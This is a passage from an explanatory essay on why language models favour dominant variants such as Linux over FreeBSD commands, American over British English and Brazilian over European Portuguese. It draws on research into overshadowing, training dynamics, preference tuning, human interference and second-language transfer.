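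Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall in terms of *loss*, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. At a ratio of 5:1, the rare prompts contribute about a sixth of the total loss if the model predicts every prompt equally badly. Most of the early adjustments therefore improve the model's prediction of the dominant answer, and the model can improve quickly by giving that answer whenever the shared tokens appear. Once the model handles the dominant prompts well, they contribute little loss. The rare prompts then account for much of the remaining loss, and training starts to correct the errors on them. In the experiments, the recovery began as the rare prompts' share of the loss approached its peak.

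Higher popularity ratios unexpectedly led to faster recovery, but the experiment's design may explain this. Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed when they changed the ratio. With 2.6 million tokens and six tokens per example, the data can hold about 72,000 rare facts at 5:1 but only about 4,300 at 100:1. A model with fewer exceptions to learn can finish sooner, so the result doesn't show that more competition makes an individual rare fact easier to learn.

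Both groups used Pythia models, random tokens, the same learning rate and, for their main comparisons, a relative length of 5. If *R* eventually falls to zero under those conditions, the log-linear law may describe models partway through learning and not a permanent limit. But *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* reports that training continued until the models converged, so the two results are hard to reconcile fully.

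Huang and colleagues argue that finished commercial models still show the pull because real training data contains so many different rare facts that training ends before the model has corrected them all. In their experiments, models needed more epochs to recover when the dataset was larger or when the invented facts were written in ordinary English. Developers of large models also can't train on the whole web dozens of times. The explanation is plausible, but it extrapolates from experiments on at most 26 million tokens to training runs on trillions.

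### The same pattern in ordinary language training

Models trained on ordinary text provide independent evidence. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models as they learned to finish sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model must name that person. The answer is Mary, but text often repeats a name that has already occurred twice, which here is John. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia 160M preferred the correct name in only 31.7% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two. It later became almost perfect.

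A score below chance shows a preference for the wrong answer, since random guessing would score about at chance. The model's overall loss on ordinary text kept falling during the same period, so a developer who tracked only that loss would have missed the problem.

Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether imbalance alone could cause such a dip. They trained small models on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98% of the examples, the correct answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the first symbol appeared again at the end, and the correct answer was the middle one. All ten models did worse than chance on these exceptions for part of training. In another experiment, they mixed sentences like the one about Mary and John into text from Wikipedia. Without these sentences, at the end of training the model still preferred the repeated name and was right only 28.3% of the time. When the sentences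 made up 5% of the mixture, accuracy dipped to 45.7% and then rose to 90.3%.

The largest dip in accuracy came in a test that more closely resembles the problem of variants. The prompt stated the capital of one country, then the capital of another, and then asked about the first again. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 8.3% before rising to 91.7%. However, Dahiya and Blondin found no such dip in subject-verb agreement, so competition between a common pattern and an exception doesn't always produce one.

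### Which parts of the model carry the cue

Language models contain *attention heads*, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the point where the model makes a prediction. To produce an answer specific to FreeBSD, some head has to bring forward the word "FreeBSD". Huang and colleagues looked for such heads by giving a model two prompts that differed only in the distinguishing token. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the model's preference for the rare answer, then removed the connections that contributed least. The remaining network is called a *circuit*.

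The distinguishing token made up one fifth of each prompt, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give it a weight of 0.2. Heads that gave the token more weight appeared in the circuit as overshadowing declined and tended to disappear as overshadowing grew. In one model, a head in layer 5 attended strongly to the token and passed information to the next processing block. From that point on, the rare answer ranked above the dominant one.

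This is a correlation, but Huang and colleagues also changed the model's answers by cutting connections. For one invented question, a fine-tuned Pythia 410M gave the start of the dominant answer a probability of 37.2% and the start of the rare answer 17.7%. After the cuts, the start of the dominant answer fell to 3.8% and the start of the rare answer rose to 46.3%. Cutting connections can't add a fact, so the model must have already stored something about the rare answer. The size of the change is less informative, because the researchers chose how much to cut by searching for the setting that most favored the rare answer on that prompt.

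Dahiya and Blondin's interventions give firmer evidence about cause. They used one set of prompts to identify attention heads that copied the repeated name, then replaced those heads' output on different prompts. This weakened the preference for the wrong name in every model they tested. They also found a head that suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained model but does almost nothing early in training. Copying its final parameters into the early model produced 35 to 68% of the improvement that further training would bring. These models learned the common pattern first and developed the ability to override it later.

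### How learning one answer changes another

A model doesn't keep its Linux and FreeBSD knowledge in separate compartments. Both depend on many of the same parameters, so an adjustment that improves one answer can alter the other. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how a single training step on one prompt changes a model's predictions for another. For the first token of an answer, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes their result as:

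change in log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here *x* is the prompt in the training example, *y* is its answer, *x*′ is the other prompt and π is the probability the model assigns. *G* measures how far the model's prediction for the training prompt is from the correct answer. *K* measures how strongly the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. *A* converts the resulting change in the model's raw scores into a change in log-probability, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

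The pull depends on similarity as well as frequency. If *x* is a question about `sed` on Linux and *x*′ is the same question about FreeBSD, *K* is likely to be large because nearly all the words match. Training on the Linux question then raises the probability of the Linux command for the FreeBSD question too. The same training step should barely affect the answer to a question about Portuguese grammar, which has little in common with either.

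Suppose that one Linux example moves the FreeBSD answer towards the Linux command by a twentieth as much as one FreeBSD example moves it away. With 100 Linux examples for every FreeBSD example, the total push towards the Linux command is five times as strong as the push away from it. The numbers match the cue arithmetic, but here the cue is weak because the model processes the two prompts in overlapping ways. If the model learned to process them more separately, it would give the cue more weight.

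The balance can shift as training continues. Once the model predicts the Linux command correctly, *G* is close to zero and further Linux examples barely change the model. The FreeBSD examples still produce large errors, so each one changes the model more. This fits the rise and fall that Huang and colleagues observed, and it suggests that a rare variant can catch up if training keeps including examples of it.

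Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that *R* was higher where the adjustments from different training examples agreed more closely. The imbalance itself could cause both the higher *R* and the greater agreement, since a dataset with more copies of one pattern will produce more similar adjustments. Ren and Sutherland also offer only a hypothesis when they suggest that fine-tuning can make a model answer one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

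### How preference tuning sharpens a majority

Post-training can enlarge a majority that the model learned in pretraining. In *preference tuning*, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Developers commonly train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages moving too far from the *reference model*, the language model as it was before preference tuning.

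Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed what this method aims for when there are two possible answers:

odds after tuning = odds in the reference model × (odds that raters prefer the answer)^(1/β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the Linux command leads by 5 to 1, as in the earlier case, and raters prefer it by 2 to 1. With β at 1, the odds become 10 to 1. With β at 0.5, they become 20 to 1, so sampling would produce the FreeBSD command only about once in 21 attempts. With β at 0.1, which Xiao and colleagues also tried, they exceed 5,000 to 1.

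Without a penalty, if 51% of raters favor one answer and 49% the other, the model earns the most reward by always giving the first. The penalty prevents this, but it also preserves the reference model's imbalance, so when raters have no preference, the odds stay at 5 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme result *preference collapse* and point out that a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it, because the imbalance comes from the reference model.

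Raters may also favor common variants. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that studied overshadowing) found that people comparing answers tend to prefer familiar text, and verified this in existing preference data. Someone who has only used Linux, for example, may find `sed -i 's/a/b/' file` more natural than the version with the extra quotation marks. The pull would then come from both the reference model and the rater.

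Preference tuning can also help. If raters test the commands on FreeBSD and prefer the correct one by 100 to 1, then with β at 1, tuning turns a 5-to-1 lead for Linux into a 20-to-1 lead for FreeBSD. Tuning also strengthens a correct answer that is already the most likely, so a model that responds correctly to "on FreeBSD" may become more reliable. The risk is greatest when the cue is weak or the raters can't tell the variants apart.

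Another method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), doesn't need a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair and lowers that of the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland identified a side effect they call *squeezing*, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) examines further. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer tends to concentrate probability on outputs that were already likely. The effect grows stronger as the rejected answer becomes less probable, and after too much training even the preferred answer can lose probability. A FreeBSD command that appears in neither half of a pair could therefore lose probability to the Linux one.

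Post-training can concentrate much more of the probability on one answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested models on prompts that several numbers could reasonably complete. Base models, which have had only pretraining, gave their most probable token 28% of the probability on average, close to the ideal of 23%. Chat models gave theirs 66%. The most probable token was the same before and after post-training in only 48% of cases, so post-training often made a different answer dominant instead of strengthening the old one.

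*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that the problem has persisted. It reports that instruction-tuned models can state how common different answers should be but fail to produce them in those proportions, and it traces the failure to post-training. These comparisons cover post-training as a whole, so they can't show how much preference tuning contributed. They also measure how models choose among several acceptable answers, so for variants they are better evidence about defaults than about overrides.

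## Do human memory and second-language learning show the same effect?

Psychologists have found a similar problem in people. In 1893 John Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards, each showing one of ten words or pictures, into piles. He then rearranged the piles and had people sort the deck again. The second round took considerably longer, and people often made mistakes that followed the first arrangement, as MacLeod recounts in *Interference theory*, a survey of this research. People slowed down very little when the second deck had different words or pictures, so tiredness wasn't the cause.

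The misplaced cards were directed errors, since each would have been right under the old arrangement. The control deck also fits the account of variants, because the old habit interfered only when the same card required a new response.

### Competing memories

In *proactive interference*, earlier learning impairs later learning, as in Bergström's experiment. In *retroactive interference*, later learning impairs an earlier memory. Psychologists often study both with lists of word pairs. A person might first learn to answer "river" with "lamp", then with "chair". Trouble recalling "chair" is proactive interference, and trouble recalling "lamp" is retroactive.

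In the first half of the twentieth century, most researchers concentrated on retroactive interference. If people forgot part of a list within a week, researchers usually blamed interference from what they had done during that week. Underwood questioned this in 1957. He compared experiments in which people had learned different numbers of earlier lists before learning the one they were tested on a day later. According to Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*, people who had learned only one list recalled 70 to 80% of it, while people who had already learned twenty others recalled about 20% of the latest one. Recall therefore depended strongly on the amount of competing material, much as the ratio of common to rare examples matters in the overshadowing experiments.

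Competing material may cause forgetting in two ways. In 1932 John McGeoch proposed that responses compete, so a person trying to recall "lamp" recalls "chair" instead. In 1940 Melton and Irwin found that competition couldn't be the whole cause. As people practiced the second list more, they forgot more of the first but gave fewer answers from the second by mistake. Melton and Irwin concluded that learning the second response also weakens the first, an effect they called *unlearning*.

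Directed errors can become rarer while interference grows, because a weakened memory can also lead to no answer or an unrelated one. A low rate of directed errors in a test of a language model therefore doesn't rule out interference.

A distinctive setting can protect a memory. In 1951 Bilodeau and Schlosberg had people learn two lists, either in the same room or in two very different rooms. People who had changed rooms later recalled the first list better. The room worked as a cue that helped them keep the two sets of answers apart.

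### Similar questions with different answers

Early researchers disagreed about whether similar material interferes more. In 1920 Edward Robinson had people memorize four-digit numbers and then spend three minutes on another task. Memorizing more four-digit numbers considerably impaired their recall of the first ones, while multiplying numbers, memorizing consonants or poetry, and reading prose impaired it much less. But similarity can also help, as when someone who can drive one car drives another.

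Charles Osgood offered a solution in 1949 by separating the similarity of the stimuli (what a person responds to) from the similarity of the responses. His *transfer surface* is a three-dimensional graph whose height shows the effect of earlier learning for each combination of the two similarities. The effect is small when the stimuli have nothing in common and grows as they become more alike, while the responses determine whether earlier learning helps or interferes. It helps most when both stimuli and responses are the same, and it interferes most when the stimuli are the same but the responses are different or opposed.

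Two questions about `sed` that differ only in the name of the operating system are nearly identical stimuli, so Osgood's surface predicts a strong effect. The direction of the effect is less obvious because the two commands are also nearly identical, and Osgood's theory predicts less interference the more similar the two responses are. *The effects of meaningful similarity and practice in the transfer of training*, a University of Hawaii thesis, set out to assess this prediction. In one sense it holds for `sed`, since someone who knows the Linux command already knows most of the FreeBSD one. But transfer can be positive for most of the command and negative at the one point where an error makes it fail.

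### When later training erases earlier learning

Neural networks also show a more extreme effect, *catastrophic interference*, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. A network that learns one task and then trains only on another can lose most of its ability to do the first.

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained small models on English and then on German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language and six passes through the data. The models rapidly lost nearly all their English once training on it stopped. In a separate experiment with the order reversed, making 48 passes through the first language instead of six didn't prevent the loss either. Adults who emigrate, by contrast, don't usually forget their first language entirely. *Interference and Forgetting* likewise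 describes material that people have forgotten as hard to recall under ordinary conditions, not as gone.

Catastrophic interference is retroactive and occurs when one kind of example disappears from training. The pull toward the common variant arises while the training data still contains both variants, and the model can retain the rare answer without using it. Mixing old examples into later training can prevent catastrophic interference. When Constantinescu and colleagues kept some English in the second stage, the models retained all of their English. Mixing does not always prevent the pull, since a model that gives Linux commands to FreeBSD users has usually had both systems' commands in its training data throughout.

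### What a first language does to a second

Linguists call a person's first language the *L1* and a later one the *L2*. *Transfer* is the effect of the L1 on the L2. It is positive where the L1 helps and negative where it causes errors. For example, Japanese has no articles, so Japanese learners of English may write "I went to library". This is a directed error because it follows the pattern of their L1.

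Robert Lado's *Linguistics Across Cultures* (1957) presented a method for predicting such errors, called *contrastive analysis*. A teacher compares the two languages feature by feature and expects learners to find the similar features easy and the different ones hard. Terence Odlin's *Language Transfer* (1989) treated transfer more broadly, as the influence of similarities and differences between the target language and any language a person already knows. This influence can also lead learners to avoid a difficult construction, in which case they make few mistakes with it.

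From the late 1970s, Eric Kellerman argued that transfer depends on how close learners believe two languages to be, as well as on how close they actually are. Dutch uses *breken* for both breaking a leg and waves breaking on rocks, and English uses *break* for both. Kellerman's Dutch students readily expected English to share the first use but were more doubtful about the second, which they treated as peculiar to Dutch. Learners who consider two languages close will carry over more, which saves effort but causes errors where the languages differ.

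False friends, words that look alike in two languages but have different meanings, are a clear example of how learners can be misled by a similar word in a language they already know. In Spanish, *exquisito* describes delicious food, but the Portuguese word *esquisito* means "odd", so a Spanish speaker might call a meal odd when trying to praise it in Portuguese. A Japanese speaker is unlikely to make this mistake because no Japanese word suggests it. However, the similarity between Spanish and Portuguese also helps the Spanish speaker understand far more Portuguese than the Japanese speaker can.

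Language models can acquire learner-like errors if they are trained on a first language and then a second. In *Dango*, Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on Japanese, then taught it English with about 9,000 short textbook-style lessons. Ordinary Japanese web text contains so much English that a model trained on it scored 91.7% on an English grammar test. After Matta and colleagues removed most of that English, the score stayed near 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

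Dango's English had many errors typical of Japanese speakers, including in articles, prepositions and tenses. Matta and colleagues compared its error rates in seven areas of grammar with those in essays by Japanese students, using a measure of divergence that is zero for identical patterns. Dango scored 0.011, and a model of the same size trained on Japanese and English together scored 0.049. The second model rarely made grammatical errors, though it was also trained on far more English. Dango's errors were slightly closer to those of Korean students, at 0.009. Korean grammar resembles Japanese grammar, so the pattern is consistent with transfer, but it doesn't identify Japanese specifically as the source.

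### One second language after fifteen first languages

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained many small models that differed in only a few respects, to separate the influence of the L1 from that of the amount of training. Each model used the 12-layer GPT-2 design and learned English as its L2. The 15 first languages ranged from German, the closest to English in grammar, to Japanese, the most distant, based on a database of features such as word order.

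Every model trained for 64,000 steps, or about a billion tokens. Training on English began immediately or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps, a setting called the *step of exposure*. From then on the two languages alternated, so the model didn't lose its L1. If half of the mixed data was English, the model that started English at step 48,000 trained on about seven times as much L1 data as English. A later start therefore meant that the L1 came first and also made up more of the training data.

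The test was BLiMP, with its 67,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. For each L1, Issam and colleagues also trained an English-only model as a baseline and scored transfer in two parts:

positive transfer = pairs that only the bilingual model gets right ÷ all pairs

negative transfer = pairs that only the English-only model gets right ÷ all pairs

Overall accuracy can hide both. If an L1 corrects 5% of the answers and spoils another 5%, accuracy doesn't change.

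The models took the test twice, once with the English sentences alone and once with *priming*, in which a translation of the acceptable sentence into the L1 came first. Psychologists use priming to bring one language to mind while a person uses another. In the models, priming made the L1's influence much easier to see.

Without priming, the first languages initially differed little from one another. When both languages were present from the start, the rank correlation between distance and negative transfer had a strength of 0.37, which could easily arise by chance with 15 languages (p = 0.175). When English was introduced after 48,000 steps, the correlation was at least 0.74 (the paper also gives 0.84), and negative transfer increased with distance about 2.6 times as steeply.

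Priming increased both positive and negative transfer, but a stronger L1 mainly increased the negative transfer. Averaged over the 15 languages, priming added 6.9 percentage points of positive transfer in models that learned both languages from the start, 7.8 points in those that started English after 16,000 steps and 7.6 points in those that started it after 48,000. The negative transfer it added rose from 7.6 points in the first group to 10.6 in the last. Issam and colleagues attribute the difference to skill in English. A model must have learned enough English to connect the two languages before it can benefit from a rule they share, but a dominant L1 can interfere without that connection.

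Negative transfer on this scale includes more than interference. The baseline trained only on English for 64,000 steps and saw about eight times as much English as the models trained on it last, so some of the pairs that only the baseline got right reflect those models' sparse knowledge of English. Two separately trained models will also disagree on some pairs by chance. But all 15 models with the same starting point saw the same amount of English, so neither explanation accounts for the relationship with distance.

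In the priming experiments, Issam and colleagues also tried translations with the words in random order, which added about twice as much harm as unrelated sentences did. Some of the harm from a normal translation might therefore be caused by confusion from foreign text rather than by L1 grammar. But with later starts, the primed models fell furthest behind the baseline when the translations were good, which confusion alone wouldn't explain.

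### Where the first language enters the answer

Issam and colleagues used the *logit lens*, a technique that turns a model's intermediate state into a prediction, as if the model had stopped at that layer. Through the first six layers, priming produced some harm and almost no benefit, whatever the L1. In later layers, the harm declined and the benefit rose sharply when the L1 was German, French or Spanish, but the harm kept growing when it was Japanese, Korean or Thai.

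They also looked for units that responded more strongly to acceptable sentences than to unacceptable ones. Most of these were in layers 5 to 7 without priming and in layers 10 and 11 with priming. The effect of switching off the attention units among them depended on the L1. Models with a close L1 then benefited less from priming, and models with a distant L1 were harmed less by it. At the latest starting point, the correlation between this effect and L1 distance had a strength of 0.73. The effect of switching off feed-forward units, which process each position separately, showed no such relationship.

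Attention carries the L1's influence into the answer. The evidence that this happens in the deep layers is less direct, because it comes from the logit lens and the position of the units. The comparison of attention with feed-forward units didn't separate early layers from late ones.

Larger models seem to have a similar division. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) found that in Qwen3-32B the internal states for a question in English and the same question in Spanish or French were almost identical through the middle layers. English dominated the intermediate predictions until about layer 55, after which the language of the question became more likely. Retraining only the last two layers changed the language of the answers. On multiple-choice questions with English instructions, the share of answers in the language of the question rose from 8% to nearly 100%, and accuracy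 improved. Retraining randomly chosen layers also changed the language but ruined the answers.

### Do close languages interfere more or less?

Issam and colleagues found that distant languages interfere most. If operating systems follow the same pattern, Linux should interfere with FreeBSD less than a very different operating system would. Osgood's surface and false friends suggest that Linux should interfere more. Experiments on current models don't settle which prediction is right.

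*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for more interference between close languages. *Translationese* is text with traces of translation from another language. For each language, Valentini and colleagues trained a classifier to tell original writing from human translations, then applied it to text that models had written directly in that language. The classifier labeled 60.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts and 37.6% of Llama 3.3's as translated in German, and 56.6% and 34.7% in Spanish. The shares were lower in Greek and Pashto, which are further from English and have less training data.

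Valentini and colleagues suggest that German and Spanish may be so close to English that a model has trouble suppressing English patterns. They also suggest that German and Spanish training data probably contains more translated text, which a model would imitate, and that English patterns may be less noticeable in Greek and Pashto because those languages allow very flexible word order. They test none of these explanations. The percentages are also hard to compare across languages because each comes from a separate classifier. The Pashto classifier was right only 87.5% of the time on human texts, compared with more than 99% for the others.

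The traces were also subtle. Frequent use of *auch* ("also") was one of the strongest signs of original German, and the models used the word less than native writers did. A native speaker who judged a small sample of sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated. Using a common word too rarely makes a text slightly unnatural without making any single sentence wrong.

LinguaMap found a different pattern. When Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions in languages other than English, it answered in the language of the question 45% of the time if the instructions were also in that language, but only 8% of the time if the instructions were in English. They report that, across different kinds of prompt, the drop was often larger for languages further from English. But this test measures which language a model answers in, and English instructions are a reason to answer in English.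 It would not detect English idioms in an otherwise perfect French answer.

Results from grammar tests also vary between studies. Constantinescu and colleagues trained each model on one of eleven natural languages and then on an equal amount of English. Models with an L1 closer to English predicted English text slightly better, but their BLiMP scores followed no clear order, and the programming language Java helped more than most of the natural languages. This doesn't necessarily contradict Issam and colleagues, who also found no reliable relationship with distance until the L1 had a lead.

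### Average scores and diverging items

A general grammar test and a set of diverging items can give opposite results for the same pair of L1s. As an invented example, suppose a close L1 shares 90% of the tested rules with English and a distant one shares 40%. A shared rule raises accuracy by 5 points for either L1. A conflicting rule lowers it by 10 points for the distant L1 and by 20 for the close one, whose sentences are easier to confuse with English ones.

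| | Close L1 | Distant L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules shared with the L2 | 90% | 40% |
| Loss on each diverging item | 20 points | 10 points |
| Gain from shared rules, averaged over the test | 4.5 points | 2 points |
| Loss from diverging rules, averaged over the test | 2 points | 6 points |
| Overall change | +2.5 points | −4 points |

The close L1 looks better on the whole test, even though it interferes twice as much where it differs from English. Scoring positive and negative transfer separately doesn't fix this, because negative transfer is measured as a share of all pairs. The distant L1 has three times as much negative transfer here only because it conflicts with English more often.

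BLiMP covers English grammar in general, and Issam and colleagues pooled its 67 kinds of contrast whether or not the L1 had the same rule. Their result therefore shows that distant languages do more harm in total, but not whether they do more harm per grammatical difference from English. Testing that would require marking which contrasts follow a different rule in each L1 and comparing error rates on those alone.

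The choice of items mattered in the same way in Co and Konuganti's chess experiment, where the gap appeared only on diverging positions. Issam and colleagues' experiment with writing systems also suggests that similarity can both help and harm. They rewrote seven first languages, including Russian, Hindi and Japanese, in the Latin alphabet and trained new models. Priming then helped more than before. It also did more harm on average, but with only seven languages that increase could be due to chance.

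So a close relationship between variants probably means fewer errors overall but more persistent errors on diverging items. Osgood's theory, false friends and the overshadowing results all suggest the second effect, but no experiment here measured it directly by comparing near and distant languages on diverging items in a language model.

### Where the comparison with people fails

A second-language learner has years of experience with the first language before starting the second. Most language models do not learn one variant before the other, because pretraining mixes examples of both. A model is trained on Linux manual pages both before and after a FreeBSD page, for example. The distinction between proactive and retroactive interference therefore has no clear meaning for these models, and the dominant variant prevails because it is common, not because it came first.

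The order of training matters. Issam and colleagues trained more models on the same unequal amounts of each language but mixed the languages from the start. Positive and negative transfer both fell, but negative transfer fell more. Experiments that teach one language first therefore probably overstate the harm a dominant variant does in ordinary pretraining.

Still, a model can learn some patterns before others even when its training data is in no particular order. Dahiya and Blondin's models, for example, learned a common pattern before its exceptions. Frequency can thus give the dominant variant a head start somewhat like that of a first language, though this head start may shrink while both variants remain in the data.

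When a developer fine-tunes a finished model on one variant, the model learns the variants in a fixed order, much as a second-language learner does. For example, a model may learn mostly about Linux and then train on FreeBSD manuals. The model loses what it learned first more easily than a language learner does. If the new data contains nothing about Linux, it may start to give FreeBSD commands to Linux users.

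## How strong is the pull between dialects and national varieties?

The pull between varieties of one language is strongest when the prompt doesn't name a variety. When a user asks for the rare variety, some models comply almost completely and others still write mostly in the dominant one. Portuguese provides the clearest measurements, because a single test covers defaults, overrides, drift and blends.

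### Portuguese with and without a request

Ferreira and colleagues ran 20 models through 74 dialogues containing 203 user messages. Each model completed the dialogues three times, once with no variety specified, once with the first message requesting Brazilian Portuguese, and once with it requesting European Portuguese. Gemini 3 Flash scored the replies from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European). It was also one of the models tested, but a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave its replies similar scores.

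| Model | No request | Asked for Brazilian | Asked for European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.1 | 12.2 | 86.1 |
| Salamandra 7B | 34.5 | 20.7 | 52.8 |
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| AMALIA 9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |

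Without a request for European Portuguese, 18 of the 20 models scored below 50. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and AMALIA, whose developers trained it specifically for that variety. Adding the request raised every model's score, and 11 models reached at least 86. Five stayed below 50, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

On average, the models ended 27 points short of fully European when asked for European, but only 11 points short of fully Brazilian when asked for Brazilian. The smaller gap overstates how well they follow the Brazilian request, because a model that defaults to Brazilian would score well even if it ignored the request. AMALIA is a better test because its default is European. When asked for Brazilian, it scored 34.8, further from the target than any other model. The direction of the pull therefore depends on how developers train a model, and can't be explained simply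 by Brazilian Portuguese being easier to write.

A model with a strong default can still follow a request for another variety. Sabiá-4, which specializes in Brazilian Portuguese, had the most Brazilian default but reached 87.2 when asked for European Portuguese. Salamandra's default was much less Brazilian, but its output moved only 18 points towards European on request.

The test included six pairs of small and large models, each pair from the same family and roughly the same generation. In all six, the larger model came closer to European Portuguese when asked to write it. The overshadowing papers would predict the opposite, though larger models may also know more European Portuguese. The biggest improvement was from Qwen3 8B, which scored 32.7 on request, to the newer Qwen3.5 9B, which is almost the same size and scored 86.1. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to changes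 in training.

Scores near the middle are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B's 47.7 could come from a mixture of European and Brazilian replies, or from replies that each blend the two. Language experts who read a sample of replies to the European request found that the weaker models kept several features of Brazilian grammar, including putting pronouns before the verb, using gerunds and addressing the user as *você*. These models also used Brazilian words such as *geladeira* ("refrigerator") and were inconsistent in spelling and accents. Vocabulary seems easier to switch than grammar, since the blended replies were European only in some of their words. This may be because a reply can need only a few distinctive nouns, while nearly every sentence requires a choice about verbs or pronouns.

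Blends may also help explain why drift occurred mainly in models whose first replies were only weakly European. The Brazilian forms in each reply become part of the next prompt, while the request for European Portuguese remains a single instruction at the top. However, the test covers only short conversations. User messages average 14 words, and 31 of the 74 dialogues have only two user messages, so the scores for third replies come from the other 43. The different mix of topics in those 43 is unlikely to have caused the drift, since scores in the other two settings stayed steady.

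### What models know about European Portuguese

A model may fall short of a request for European Portuguese because it knows too little of the variety. *ALBA* (Vieira, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests this knowledge with 800 questions written by language experts, 100 in each of eight areas. The questions on language variety ask a model to tell European from Brazilian sentences, convert one into the other, or recognize regional words from places such as the Alentejo and the Azores. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

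On language variety, GPT-5 scored 98.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.5. The best model with downloadable parameters, Gemma 3 12B, scored 52.8, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8. Llama's weak response to requests for European Portuguese is therefore likely due in part to limited knowledge of that variety.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every case. Qwen3 8B scored higher than Apertus 8B on the knowledge questions (44.8 against 37.8) but much lower when asked to write European Portuguese (32.7 against 61.0). It apparently has knowledge that it doesn't use in ordinary replies. Vieira and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning helped Qwen3 8B on their test as a whole, and reasoning may be more useful for analyzing a sentence than for choosing every word of a conversation.

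The errors also suggest both causes. Some models invented slang and regional terms, which sparse knowledge would explain, and some confused the two varieties, which interference would explain. Without separate counts, we can't tell which kind of error was more common.

High scores in the other areas of *ALBA* don't guarantee answers in European Portuguese, because the marking is lenient about variety. One of the experts' sample answers received 4 out of 5 for explaining "crocodile tears" correctly, even though its example sentence was Brazilian, with *carteira de motorista* for a driving license instead of *carta de condução*.

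### American English from training data to output

Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British English forms from the training data through to the models' answers. Of their 1,813 matched pairs, 1,538 differ in spelling, such as *color* and *colour*, and 275 are different words, such as *elevator* and *lift*.

In the six pretraining corpora, the average American share was 73–87% for spelling and 61–75% for vocabulary. Wikipedia was the least American on both measures, and BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, was the most.

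Word pairs miss differences such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend", so Nayeem and Rafiei also built a classifier called DiAlign. It divides a text into overlapping phrases of two to five words and discards those that contain names or consist only of very common words such as "of the". It then looks up how often each remaining phrase occurs in American and in British books published since 1950:

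evidence from a phrase = |log₂(*a* ÷ *b*)| × |*a* − *b*| ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the phrase's frequencies in American and British books. A phrase three times as common in American books adds 0.79 to the American side, while one only 10% more common adds less than 0.01. Phrases containing a word from the list of pairs count one and a half times as much. A text's American score is the American evidence divided by all the evidence, and DiAlign labels the text American if the score is above one half. It labeled 72–80% of the documents sampled from each corpus American.

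American forms are also the majority in the 21 post-training datasets. They make up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences of the listed words, and 65 to 90% in individual datasets. Their share is 81% in data for preference tuning, reward models and safety training. It is 82% in OpenHermes 2.5, one of the datasets, which consists of synthetic text. Developers who train on text written by earlier models may also pass on those models' defaults.

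The imbalance also affects the *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. Tokenizers usually keep common strings whole and split rarer ones into pieces. All nine that Nayeem and Rafiei examined needed 13–19% more tokens for British vocabulary than for American. Eight also needed 3–5% more for British spellings, while the ninth, from the Italian model Velvet, showed no reliable difference. Some of the spelling gap may come from length, since British spellings such as *travelling* and *catalogue* often have extra letters. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer derives from an American one and splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

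Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British sentences with equal numbers of tokens, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", to separate the models' preferences from the effect of the tokenizer. They tested five model families before and after post-training, and the American sentence had the higher log-probability per token in every pair. The average gap ranged across families from 0.19 to 0.30 before post-training and from 0.23 to 0.42 after it, and it grew in all five. Averaged across the families, these gaps would make the American version of a six-token sentence about 4 times as probable as the British one before post-training and 7 times as probable after it.

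This growth is consistent with post-training sharpening a majority, but a simpler explanation is that the models learned from more American text. The post-training datasets had an average American share of 89% for spelling pairs, higher than in any of the pretraining corpora. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, partly because the public datasets may differ from the data the five developers used.

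In the last stage, generation, ten models answered 300 search-engine questions and 300 questions from Reddit in about 50 words each, once in "English" and once in "British English". Nayeem and Rafiei removed any question that contained a listed word, so that the question wouldn't suggest a variety. For six of the models, the table gives the share of answers that DiAlign labeled American.

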